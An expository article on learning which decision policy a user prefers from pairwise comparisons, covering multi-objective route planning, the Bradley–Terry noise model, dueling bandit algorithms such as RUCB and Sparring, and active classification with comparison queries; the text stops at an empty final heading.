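# Learning which decision policy a user prefers from pairwise comparisons

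## Policies, objectives and the kinds of answer a user can give

Preference elicitation is the study of how to find out what a person wants by asking questions. A system that acts on someone's behalf needs it whenever the right action depends on the person as well as on the facts. For example, two travellers with the same destination and the same traffic may want different routes. In learning from pairwise comparisons, the user answers each question by choosing the better of two options. The options are often policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. "Take the motorway unless the radio reports a jam" is a policy, whereas a single drive along the motorway is one possible result of following it.

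*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses route planning as an example. People who navigate with Google Maps care about the average arrival time, the worst arrival time, traffic, the road surface and the scenery. A planner can estimate how each policy performs on each of these objectives. But it can't work out from a map how many minutes of delay a sea view is worth to a particular driver, and the driver usually can't say either. Hardly anyone could state a preference like the paper's mock answer, "3 for the scenery objective, 2 for the traffic objective". If a driver could, the planner would be left with an ordinary optimization problem.

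### From a decision problem to a single number

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a starting state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the traveller got there. For problems with several objectives, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines the reward as a list of numbers, one per objective. Higher numbers must always be better, so travel time is recorded as time saved.

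A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run of a policy. Because traffic is random, a single policy can produce many different trajectories. In an example from Shao and colleagues, driving to the airport usually takes 40 minutes, but one time in ten there is an accident and it takes three hours. The subway always takes an hour. Driving is faster on average, at 54 minutes, but one of its two trajectories takes three times as long as the subway.

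To get a policy's value vector, add up the rewards along each trajectory, objective by objective, and average over trajectories according to their probabilities. For a process of H steps this is

V = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_H₋₁],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the reward vectors at successive steps and E is the expected value. (Roijers and colleagues treat processes without a fixed end and discount later rewards. The difference does not matter for what follows.)

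Value vectors alone often fail to settle which of two policies is better, since one may be ahead on speed and the other on scenery. The missing ingredient is the preference vector w, the hidden list of weights that the user gives to the objectives. Multiplying each entry of the value vector by its weight and summing gives the personalized value:

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_kV_k for k objectives.

It is a fairly strong assumption that users care only about expected totals. Under it, a driver who dreads missing a flight needs a separate objective for missed flights, because average travel time does not capture that fear.

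Suppose a driver cares about speed and scenery, and the planner has three policies. Policy A stays on the motorway, B follows the coast, and C leaves the motorway halfway. The driver's hidden weights for speed and scenery are (1, 2), so one point of scenery is worth two points of speed.

| Policy | Speed | Scenery | Personalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1×4 + 2×1 = 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1×1 + 2×3 = 7 |
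| C | 3 | 2.5 | 1×3 + 2×2.5 = 8 |

C is the best policy for this driver, although it comes first on neither objective. For a driver with weights (2, 1), the values would be 9, 5 and 8.5, so A would be best. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the best policy depends only on the ratio of the scenery weight to the speed weight. A is best when that ratio is below 2/3, C when it is between 2/3 and 4, and B when it is above 4.

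Roijers and colleagues argue that stating weights for objectives means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Their example is a new train line that would speed up a transport system but spoil a beautiful view. An economist could put a price on the view by measuring the fall in nearby house prices, but they would instead have the system compute every policy that is optimal for some weights and let the user pick one. This works well with three policies. It works less well when the set is very large or infinite, as Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, and the system then has to narrow the set by asking questions.

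### Scores, verdicts and comparisons

A score is a numerical answer about one option. If the driver scores A at exactly 6 and B at exactly 7, the planner has two equations:

4w₁ + w₂ = 6
w₁ + 3w₂ = 7

The second gives w₁ = 7 − 3w₂. Substituting this into the first gives 28 − 11w₂ = 6, so w₂ = 2 and w₁ = 1. These two answers determine both weights, and the planner can compute that C is worth 8 without the user scoring it. With k objectives, k exact scores are enough, provided none of the k value vectors is a weighted sum of the others.

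This method relies on the user's ratings being exact. If a driver finds A and B about equally good and rates both 7, the inferred weights are roughly (1.27, 1.91). The planner still chooses C, but only because C leads by a wide margin.

A single-policy verdict is a yes-or-no answer about one policy. In *IMO3*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) model a system designer who sees one value vector and replies "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The chance of "acceptable" rises with the policy's personalized value. They interpret the reply as a judgement against an implicit baseline, such as the policy already in use. If the driver's private baseline is 6.5 and the answers contain no errors, A fails while B and C pass. The planner can then infer that A is worse than B and C, but not which of those two is better.

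A comparison query shows two options and asks which is better. When the driver replies that B is better than A, the planner learns that

w₁ + 3w₂ > 4w₁ + w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > 1.5w₁.

The ratio of scenery weight to speed weight is therefore above 1.5. This rules out A as the best policy but sets no upper limit on the ratio. The driver prefers B by a margin of 0.2 at weights (1, 1.6) and by 17 at (1, 10), but gives the same answer in both cases, because a comparison shows, as Shao and colleagues put it, "which is better but not how much".

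The planner may not need precise weights to choose the best policy. If it asks a second question, B against C, and the driver prefers C, the ratio must be below 4. C is the best of the three policies for every ratio between 1.5 and 4, so two comparisons are enough, even though the ratio is still uncertain by a factor of more than two. This uncertainty becomes a problem when new options are added. A fourth route worth (0, 4.2) would beat C at a ratio of 2 but lose to it at 1.6, and both ratios are consistent with the driver's two answers.

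Users may also be unable to tell two policies apart. Shao and colleagues model this with a precision threshold. The user names the better policy if the personalized values differ by more than the threshold, and otherwise replies "indistinguishable". With a threshold of 1.5, the driver cannot tell A from B, or B from C, but does prefer C to A. The overall size of the weights doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does affect which policies the user can tell apart. A driver with weights (10, 20) would rank the policies in the same order but could distinguish all three, because the gaps between their values would be ten times as large.

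### What repeated answers add

So far the driver has been perfectly consistent. Real people waver, especially between options they like about equally. The commonest description of this wavering is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a hidden utility and makes the chance of preferring one option to another a logistic function of the difference:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

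With personalized values as the utilities, B's utility is 1 higher than A's (7 − 6), so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that the user picks B over A. C's utility is 2 higher than A's, so the user picks C over A about 88% of the time. If two options have equal utilities, the user picks each half the time.

The noise turns out to be informative. Running the formula backwards, the difference in utility equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. If the driver chooses B over A in 73 of 100 independent answers, the planner estimates a difference of ln(0.73/0.27), which is almost exactly 1. If C beats A in 88 of 100, the estimated difference is 2. In terms of the weights:

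−3w₁ + 2w₂ = 1
−w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 2

The solution is again (1, 2), as it was with the exact scores. A driver whose answers had no noise would choose B over A all 100 times, and the last 99 answers would add no information to the first. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for comparisons of trajectories. With unlimited data, answers with logistic noise determine the reward function more precisely than noiseless answers do, because noiseless answers show only the order of the trajectories.

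That result depends on having unlimited data. After 100 answers about A and B, the estimated difference in utility still has a standard error of about 0.23, so a true difference of 1 could easily come out as 0.6 or 1.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 2,000 answers to the same question. No user would tolerate that, and a user who remembered earlier replies would not give independent answers. In practice, analysts therefore fit a single set of utilities to answers about many different pairs, choosing the utilities that make the observed answers most probable.

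Even perfect knowledge of the choice frequencies does not fully determine a user's utilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that the model determines utilities only up to an added constant, so utilities of 106, 107 and 108 produce the same choices as 6, 7 and 8. The driver's weighted sum removes this freedom, because a policy that earns zero on every objective must have a personalized value of zero. The scale is harder to determine. Skalse and colleagues multiply the difference in utility by a constant representing the user's reliability. A planner that does not know this constant cannot distinguish a careful driver with small weights from a careless one with large weights, although both want the same route.

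A more serious worry is that the noise may not be logistic. If a driver misread 27% of all questions, regardless of the options, B would beat A 73% of the time, as before, but C would also beat A 73% of the time. The frequencies would then not show how strongly the driver prefers one policy to another. With logistic noise they do, but Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

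There is some evidence that people are not like that driver. In an experiment on risky choices that Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951, people did not always choose the better option, but they chose it more often as the difference in utility grew, according to *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper on noisy choice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Mosteller and Nogee had estimated the utilities from choice frequencies, treating a near-even split as a sign of indifference. The frequencies could also rise with the difference in utility without following the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Fitting the model produces utilities even when the model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with enough data, these utilities give the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true choice frequencies, where pairs that users compared more often count more.

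### Where the comparison query came from

Shao and colleagues used comparisons because users find numerical weights hard to state, and they took this form of query from two older lines of work. One is the theory of bandits, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns from the numerical reward it receives. Many applications have no numerical reward to observe. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the variant in which the algorithm picks two arms and observes only which one wins. Shao and colleagues cite the survey's 2021 version, whose first author is Bengs.

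The other source is active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. In *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017), the algorithm can ask whether someone liked a restaurant, which amounts to a verdict on a single policy, and also which of two restaurants she liked more. Suppose any hidden rating above zero counts as "liked", and her ratings for two restaurants are 10 and 1,000. Both get the same label, so only the comparison shows which one she prefers.

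A score can carry far more information than a comparison, because a 100-point scale has 100 possible values and a comparison has two. However, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that scores were often noisier. The two fields this problem draws on also treat error differently. Work on dueling bandits usually takes each answer as a random draw and asks the same question many times, whereas Kane and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. Shao and colleagues make the same assumption, except when the user replies "indistinguishable".

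## Dueling bandits: finding the best option from noisy comparisons

An ordinary bandit algorithm pulls one of K arms in each round, and each arm's rewards vary at random around a fixed but unknown average. To earn a high total reward, the algorithm has to split its pulls between the arm with the best record so far and arms it has tried too few times to judge. Its regret is the expected total reward from pulling the best arm every time, minus the expected total from the arms it did pull. A well-known method, upper confidence bound (UCB), takes each arm's average reward so far, adds a bonus that shrinks as pulls of that arm accumulate, and pulls the arm with the highest sum. An arm can have a high sum because it is good or because the algorithm has hardly tried it.

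With duels in place of rewards, the unknowns are winning probabilities. In the standard model, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues set out in their survey, arm i beats arm j with a fixed probability q(i, j), whatever happened in earlier duels, and q(j, i) = 1 − q(i, j). These probabilities form a K-by-K matrix. For the driver, who values routes A, B and C at 6, 7 and 8, logistic noise gives this matrix:

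| Chance that the row beats the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The gap Δ(i, j) = q(i, j) − 1/2 measures how clearly i beats j. It also supplies a substitute for the missing rewards in the definition of regret. If b is the best arm, a round that shows arms i and j costs

r = (Δ(b, i) + Δ(b, j)) / 2,

the average shortfall of the two arms. Showing the driver A and B costs (0.38 + 0.23)/2, or about 0.31. Showing B and C costs 0.12, even though the best route is on the screen. Only C against C costs nothing. That duel is also useless as a question, because any arm beats itself half the time, so an algorithm that keeps choosing it has in effect made its decision.

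Averaging the two shortfalls makes sense if the user has to use both options. If the user can take the better one, weak regret is a better measure. It counts only the smaller shortfall, so it is zero whenever the best arm is one of the two shown. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that the Winner Stays algorithm keeps its expected total weak regret below a fixed limit however long it runs, whereas the averaged regret of dueling algorithms typically grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

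### The cost of a close call

Suppose i has won a share q̂ of n duels against j. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this share is likely to stray from the true probability q:

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The observed share falls on the correct side of one half whenever its error is smaller than the gap. Setting ε = Δ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2Δ²), or about 1.84/Δ². At a winning probability of 0.75, the gap is 0.25 and 30 duels are enough. At 0.55, the gap is 0.05, one fifth the size, so it takes 738 duels, about 25 times as many.

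Hoeffding's bound overestimates the number of duels needed. By the normal approximation, if the better arm wins each duel with probability 0.55, about 270 duels are enough to put it ahead 95% of the time. But both calculations assume the gap is known in advance. An algorithm that isn't given the gap must determine when to stop as it runs. Checking after every duel whether q̂ has left a fixed 95% interval is unreliable, because each check adds another chance of stopping on a false result.

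*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses a test that allows for this. It repeats the duel until q̂ differs from one half by more than

c(n, δ) = √( ln(2n(n+1)/δ) / (2n) ).

With this threshold, Hoeffding's bound on the chance of a misleading result at the nth check is δ/(n(n+1)), and these bounds sum to δ over all n. This protection requires many duels. For δ = 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.25 after about 104 duels and to 0.05 only after about 4,060, so a 55–45 contest typically takes around four thousand duels.

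The same work builds a knockout tournament from these tests. It pairs the arms, keeps the winners and repeats until one arm is left, so sixteen arms need fifteen tests. The permitted error in round r is 6δ/(π²r²), which shrinks each round so that an arm that beats all the others wins the tournament with probability at least 1 − δ. However, the tournament has to settle every pairing it draws, even between two poor arms, and a test between two exactly equal arms will probably never end.

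### What counts as the best arm

With numerical rewards, the best arm is the one with the highest average. A matrix of winning probabilities has no such obvious answer. Consider three arms X, Y and Z, using an example from the survey:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Arms beaten | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1 | 0.725 |
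| Z | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0 | 0.225 |

A Condorcet winner beats every other arm with probability above one half, and a Copeland winner beats the largest number of arms. Here, X is both. A Borda winner has the highest average probability of winning. Here that is Y, because Y beats Z by a wide margin while X beats Z only narrowly.

If one entry changes so that Z beats X with probability 0.55, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. No arm beats all the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each arm beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners. Y is still the only Borda winner, with an average win probability of 0.725, compared with 0.5 for X and 0.275 for Z.

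The survey also describes a von Neumann winner, which always exists. It is a rule for picking an arm at random, with probabilities set so that no single arm beats the pick more than half the time. In the cycle above, it picks X with probability 5/6 and Y and Z with probability 1/12 each, so it usually picks X, which the Borda rule ranks second.

Most research on dueling bandits looks for the Condorcet winner. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, give two reasons. First, users who have to choose between the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner prefer the Condorcet winner, and how the two fare against other arms doesn't matter to that choice. Second, finding the Borda winner requires no new method. If each "pull" of an arm compares it with a random opponent and counts a win as a reward of 1, the arm's average reward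 is its Borda score, so any ordinary bandit algorithm can find the Borda winner.

Another weakness of the Borda rule is that removing a bad option can change its recommendation. In the original table, removing Z, which nobody would choose, lowers Y's average from 0.725 to 0.45 while X's stays at 0.55, so the recommendation switches from Y to X. However, a Borda winner always exists, and researchers still pursue both targets. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), for example, covers both Condorcet and Borda objectives.

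For the driver the definitions agree. If each arm has its own utility, no two utilities are equal and the winning probability rises with the difference in utility, then the arm with the highest utility wins under all of these rules. Route C beats both rivals and has the highest average, 0.81. Disagreements and cycles need some departure from that model, for example a matrix that pools many people with different tastes. (A later section takes up cycles among policies.)

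Zoghi and colleagues measured how often a Condorcet winner exists among 64 search rankers, which are rules for ordering documents in response to a query. For every subset size, a randomly chosen subset had a probability above 0.97 of containing a ranker that beats all the others in it. The probability that a subset could be put in a consistent order from best to worst fell quickly as the subsets grew, because larger subsets were more likely to contain a cycle. A cycle among the other rankers doesn't matter to an algorithm that needs only a Condorcet winner, but it violates the assumptions of two earlier algorithms, Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean, which require a complete order. These figures come from a single collection of rankers, so they are weak evidence about how one person's choices among policies would behave.

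### Relative upper confidence bound

The algorithm that Zoghi and colleagues propose, relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), assumes a Condorcet winner and nothing more about the matrix. It keeps a table of how often each arm has beaten each other arm. In round t it computes an optimistic estimate for every pair,

u(i, j) = (wins of i over j)/n + √(α ln t / n),

where n is the number of duels between i and j so far and α sets the size of the bonus. An untried pair gets a value high enough to keep both arms in contention, and u(i, i) is always 1/2. The round then goes as follows.

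1. Keep as possible champions all arms whose optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against every other arm. If none qualifies, pick a champion at random from all the arms.
2. If exactly one arm qualifies, it becomes the champion and the algorithm remembers it as its favourite. If several do, pick one at random, giving the favourite (if it is still among them) a probability of one half.
3. Choose as challenger the arm j with the highest u(j, champion). The champion itself is a candidate, with its value of 1/2, but loses ties.
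4. Hold the duel and update the table.

Suppose the driver has answered 100 questions. B has beaten A in 22 of 30 duels, C has beaten A in 26 of 30, and C has beaten B in 29 of 40. With α = 0.51, the bonus is 0.28 for 30 duels and 0.24 for 40. A's optimistic estimate against C is 0.13 + 0.28 = 0.41, which is below 0.5, so A drops out. B's is 0.275 + 0.242 ≈ 0.52, so B is still a possible champion along with C. Whichever of the two the algorithm picks as champion, the other has the highest estimate against it, so the next question compares B with C.

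If C wins that duel and the one after, B's estimate falls to 0.499. C is now the only possible champion, and no rival has an estimate above C's own 1/2, so C duels itself, which adds no regret. But the bonus keeps growing with ln t, and by round 107 B's estimate is back above 1/2 and B duels C again. A has a worse record, so its estimate doesn't pass 1/2 until about round 2,720. The algorithm therefore keeps checking its decision but spends fewer and fewer rounds doing so.

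Step 1 uses optimistic estimates of the champion's chances of winning, whereas step 3 uses optimistic estimates of each challenger's chances of beating the champion. Without this switch, the algorithm could pair an arm with itself too early and learn nothing from the duel.

Zoghi and colleagues prove that, for any α above 1/2 and with probability at least 1 − δ, total regret after T rounds stays below a constant plus

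Σ 2α(Δj + 4Δmax)/Δj² × ln T,

where the sum runs over the losing arms, Δj is the winner's gap over arm j, and Δmax is the largest such gap. The bound holds for every T at once, so nobody has to fix the number of questions in advance. It has one term per arm, which is surprising, because the matrix contains K(K − 1)/2 separate probabilities and one might expect to pay for estimating each of them.

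RUCB saves comparisons by keeping a favourite. Once the true winner has become the favourite, it is the champion in at least half of the undecided rounds. Each of those rounds compares it with a serious rival and brings that rival's estimate closer to one half. On average, RUCB compares two losing arms at most once between one such duel and the next. It never has to find out which of two losing arms is better, whereas a knockout tournament that pairs them does.

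The constant in the bound is large. For the driver's three routes, with α = 1 and δ = 0.05, the full bound is roughly 1,620 + 92 ln T. Showing the worst route twice in every round would give a regret of only 0.38T, so the bound is uninformative until about round 6,400. The constant is far larger at α = 0.51, the value used in the experiments. With sixteen arms, one of its terms has more than 270 digits. The theorem describes how regret eventually grows, so evidence that the algorithm works well over realistic numbers of rounds has to come from experiments.

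Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on sets of 16, 32 and 64 search rankers, running each algorithm 100 times on each set for up to 4.5 million duels. On every set, RUCB's average regret ended at less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE, the strongest earlier method, and RUCB's worst run had less regret than SAVAGE's best. Beat the Mean was still accumulating regret at a constant rate at the end. A search engine can collect millions of duels by mixing the results of two rankers and recording which ones its users click, but one driver cannot answer that many questions about routes.

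*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) later derived the lowest long-run regret that any reasonable algorithm can achieve and gave the first algorithm to match it. According to the survey, the variant proven to do so needs to know the number of rounds beforehand, unlike RUCB.

### Turning duels into rewards

RUCB rebuilds a bandit method for duels. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, instead leave the ordinary algorithm as it is and feed it the outcomes of duels as though they were rewards. For this they need a stronger assumption. Every arm has a hidden utility between 0 and 1, and the chance that an arm with utility v beats one with utility u is linear in the difference:

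P(v beats u) = (1 + v − u)/2.

If the opponent is fixed at utility 0.4, an arm with utility 0.8 wins 70% of its duels and one with utility 0.6 wins 60%. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0 gives an ordinary bandit problem in which the average rewards differ by half as much as the utilities. The opponent can also vary at random, as long as its average utility stays the same. But a fixed opponent is usually a poor option, and the user has to see it in every round.

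Ailon and colleagues offer three ways around this. Doubler divides time into periods of doubling length (2, 4, 8, ... rounds). Within a period, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the right-hand arm, and Doubler draws the left-hand arm at random from the previous period's right-hand choices. The distribution of left-hand arms therefore stays fixed within each period and improves from one period to the next. If the ordinary algorithm has logarithmic regret, Doubler's regret is larger by a factor of order log T.

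MultiSBM avoids that factor when the number of arms is finite. It runs a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each of the K arms. In each round, the left-hand arm's copy chooses the right-hand arm, which becomes the left-hand arm of the next round. Each copy's choices are therefore always compared against the same arm. Good right-hand choices put the best arm on the left more often, which trains that arm's copy faster and so improves later right-hand choices. As a result, the total regret in the long run is of the same order as for a single copy of UCB on an ordinary bandit problem, rather than K times as large.

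Sparring is the simplest. One bandit algorithm picks the left arm, another picks the right, and the winner's algorithm receives 1 while the loser's receives 0. Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound for it, because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing its behaviour, and the two might get stuck together on poor arms. It nevertheless had the lowest regret in all 16 of their test scenarios, each with six arms, 400 runs and up to 32,000 rounds. (They did not test it against RUCB.)

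The driver's logistic noise violates the linear formula. C's gap over B and B's gap over A are both 0.23, so the linear formula would put C's gap over A at 0.46, but it is only 0.38. This mainly makes the conversion between wins and utility less accurate. Against any fixed opponent, an arm with higher utility still wins more often, so the ordinary algorithm still has the right target. Sparring also came out ahead in the scenarios with nonlinear formulas.

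The assumption that utilities exist is harder to defend. One test scenario used a matrix that earlier researchers had estimated from a working search engine. In it, ranker C beats D by 0.04 and D beats E by 0.04, but C beats E by only 0.01. If each ranker has a single utility and the probability of winning rises with the difference in utility, C must beat E by more than 0.04. Either the estimates are off by a few hundredths, which is possible because small gaps take many comparisons to measure, or no utility function describes those rankers.

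### When the arms are policies

These algorithms can treat each policy as an arm when there are only three routes to compare. But a policy specifies an action for every situation, so the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. Ten junctions with three exits each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies and about 1.7 billion pairs, and twenty junctions give about 3.5 billion policies. RUCB's regret bound grows with the number of arms. RUCB also estimates each pair separately, so it can't use a driver's answer about one coastal route to evaluate another that differs at a single junction.

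Some structure has to link the arms, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that a utility function seems necessary when there are infinitely many. The first dueling bandit algorithm, published by Yue and Joachims in 2009, already assumed one. Its arms are points in a d-dimensional space, and their utility is smooth with a single peak. The algorithm compares its current point with a nearby one in a random direction and steps toward the nearby point if it wins. Its regret grows with T^(3/4). *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) is a more recent study of such spaces.

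Personalized value has a convenient linear structure, in which each arm is a value vector and the user's hidden weights turn it into a utility. Ailon and colleagues analyse Doubler for this kind of utility, using an ordinary bandit algorithm to learn the weights. Its regret depends on the number of dimensions, here the number of objectives, and on roughly the square root of the number of rounds, but not on the number of policies. Doubler's random opponent also becomes simpler, because the algorithm can show the average of the earlier value vectors, which is exactly the value vector of a policy that picks one of the earlier policies at random.

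Regret increases with every poor option that the user has to put up with while the algorithm learns. The goal also changes if the questions are hypothetical. When the driver only looks at two routes on a screen, a question about two terrible routes is no worse for the driver than any other. The algorithm should then minimize query complexity by asking the most informative questions, however unattractive the options.

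In other settings the options are real, and a user who keeps seeing two bad ones may leave. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies systems that already have an acceptable baseline and must not show options that fall far below it. Algorithms for ordinary bandits usually meet such a requirement by tracking the reward earned so far and experimenting only when it is enough to offset a possible loss. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so the total reward can stay uncertain forever. Deb and colleagues show that carrying over a standard algorithm's safety test unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to T, even when the algorithm knows the baseline's utilities exactly.

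To fix this, they score an option by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences. The best option scores 1/2. Over time, the scores of the better option in each pair must add up to at least 1 − α times the baseline's total, where α is now the permitted shortfall. Suppose route B is the driver's baseline, with a score of 0.27, and α is 0.1. The required average is then 0.24. A pair of routes both as poor as A scores only 0.12, so the algorithm may show it only after earlier pairs have exceeded the required average by enough to offset it.

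Each round that includes the baseline adds a credit of at least 0.027, so it takes about five of them to offset one such experiment. In those rounds, Deb and colleagues show the baseline next to whichever promising option would make the comparison most informative. This is safe because only the better option of a pair counts. Showing the baseline next to itself would also be safe, but the algorithm would learn nothing when it is most uncertain.

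The paper proves that, for linear utilities, its algorithm satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability, and that the extra regret from caution does not grow with T. In the paper's simulations, the algorithm never violated the constraint, while the same kind of algorithm without the safeguard violated it early in nearly every setting. The method requires the baseline's scores, or at least bounds on them, which may not be available for a new system.

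The regret bound also contains a factor 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in utility. This factor is about 9.5 if utilities differ by at most 2, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. The bound is therefore weakest for users with strong preferences who rarely make mistakes, because an answer that is almost certain in advance reveals little about the size of the difference.

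## Active classification: when comparisons reduce the number of questions

The comparison query also comes from research on active classification, which usually assumes correct answers and studies how few questions an algorithm needs. The algorithm has a fixed pool of n items, such as restaurants, and must find out which ones a person likes. It can ask whether the person likes a single item (a label query) or which of two items the person likes more (a comparison query).

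If the items were unrelated, labeling n of them would take n queries. Fewer queries can be enough because a hidden rating f(x) depends on an item's features, and the person likes the item when f(x) is at least zero.

### Labels alone, on a line and in a plane

Suppose only price matters, and the person likes every restaurant on one side of some price and dislikes the rest. The algorithm first queries the labels of the cheapest and most expensive restaurants. If they match, every restaurant in between has the same label. If they differ, the algorithm queries the middle restaurant, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. For n restaurants, this binary search needs at most about log₂ n + 2 queries, which is 12 for a thousand restaurants and 22 for a million.

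With two features, the rating is f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ − b. The boundary between liked and disliked restaurants is a straight line, and the liked ones lie in a half-plane. If n restaurants lie on a circle, each can be separated from all the others by a line, so the person may like that restaurant and no other. Confirming that someone likes none of them therefore takes n questions, because each "not liked" leaves the remaining restaurants open. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, credit this observation to Dasgupta (2004) and add that it holds for any n points on the circle. The points can all sit on a very short arc, so n questions may be needed even when the direction of the boundary is known to within a tiny angle. If the direction is one of D known candidates, their algorithm labels all n points in order D + log n questions.

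Another way to reduce the number of questions is to ask about restaurants that don't exist. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, explain that asking about points outside the pool lets the algorithm narrow down the line's position much as binary search would, which brings the number of queries back to logarithmic order. But a person may have no sensible answer about an invented item. Kane and colleagues point to experiments from 1992 in which such queries worked poorly with human respondents.

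A very large pool of real items can sometimes replace the invented ones. Sharma (2026) proves this in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* for boundaries through the origin, provided that random items can occur in every direction (or its opposite) and never concentrate on a plane through the origin. The number of labels then grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted share of wrong labels. But the pool Sharma's method needs grows exponentially with the number of features, even when items are spread evenly over all directions.

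### The half-plane algorithm

Comparisons solve the problem in the plane using only real items. Comparing two items with the same label shows which one lies closer to the boundary. The algorithm of Kane and colleagues repeats the following round until every item has a label.

1. Draw 30 points at random from those that still have no label.
2. Ask for the labels of all 30.
3. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the liked point Q closest to the boundary, and likewise the closest disliked point.
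4. Draw the convex hull of the liked points, which is the smallest convex shape containing them. Two of its edges meet at Q and lead to neighbouring corners P and R. Extend these edges outward from Q to form an infinite cone.
5. Label every point in this cone "liked". Do the same on the other side with "not liked".

For example, describe restaurants by spiciness and formality, and let Q = (3, 3), P = (2, 6) and R = (7, 2). The person likes all three, and likes Q least. A fourth restaurant X = (6, 5) lies outside the triangle PQR, so the three labels alone leave its label open. But X = P + R − Q, and therefore

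f(X) = f(Q) + [f(P) − f(Q)] + [f(R) − f(Q)].

The label shows that f(Q) is at least zero, and the comparisons show that neither bracket is negative, so the person must like X. The algorithm doesn't have to ask about X or learn the weights.

We can use symmetry to show why 30 points are enough. The two cones depend on only six points: Q, P, R and their three counterparts among the disliked points. If we draw 31 points and hold one back at random, cones built from all 31 contain every point, and leaving out the held-back point changes the cones only if it is one of those six. So the other 30 points fail to settle its label with probability at most 6/31, or about 19%.

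On average, then, at most 19% of the points outside the sample stay unlabelled after a round. From a pool of a million, seven rounds use at most 420 queries and leave about ten points or fewer on average, which the algorithm can query directly. The expected total number of queries is of order log n. For a pool of a hundred, the reduction is modest, because the first round takes up to 60 queries and leaves as many as 14 points to query on average.

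### Inference dimension

Kane and colleagues generalize this argument with a quantity they call inference dimension. It is the smallest k such that, for any set of k points and any rating function the problem allows, the label of at least one point follows from the answers to label and comparison queries about the others.

For a threshold on a line, k is 3. If three points share a label, the middle one's label follows from the other two. If they don't, the middle one agrees with one of its neighbours, whose label follows from the other two.

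For half-planes, k is at most 7, and its exact value is 5. The bound of 7 holds because at least four of any seven points share a label. Seen from the one of these four closest to the boundary, the other three lie within an angle of 180 degrees, so the middle one falls inside the cone formed by the outer two. With labels alone, the inference dimension of half-planes is infinite, because of the points on the circle.

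A small k leads to an efficient algorithm. Draw 4k points at random, ask for their labels and sort them with comparisons, which takes order k log k queries. To see how much this reveals, add one more random point. Among these 4k + 1 points, at least one has a label that follows from the rest. Set it aside, find another among those that remain, and continue until fewer than k are left. At least 3k + 1 of the points therefore have labels that follow from the others, so the extra point is one of them with probability above 3/4. Each round then has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining pool, and the expected total is

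O(k log k · log n).

There is also a lower bound on the number of queries. If the inference dimension is larger than k, then for some set of k points and some rating function, no point's label can be inferred from queries about the others. Each query involves at most two points, so fewer than k/2 queries leave out at least one point, whose label is then undetermined.

Together, these two bounds imply that if the inference dimension is finite, k is a constant and the number of queries grows with log n. If it is infinite, there are bad sets of every size, and a bad set of n points takes at least n/2 queries.

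*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) also uses inference dimension, to bound the errors of an algorithm that labels a stream of items and may decline to answer. An adversary has planted some of the items. Over T items, the expected number of errors grows at most roughly as T^(1−1/k).

### Why three features can defeat comparisons

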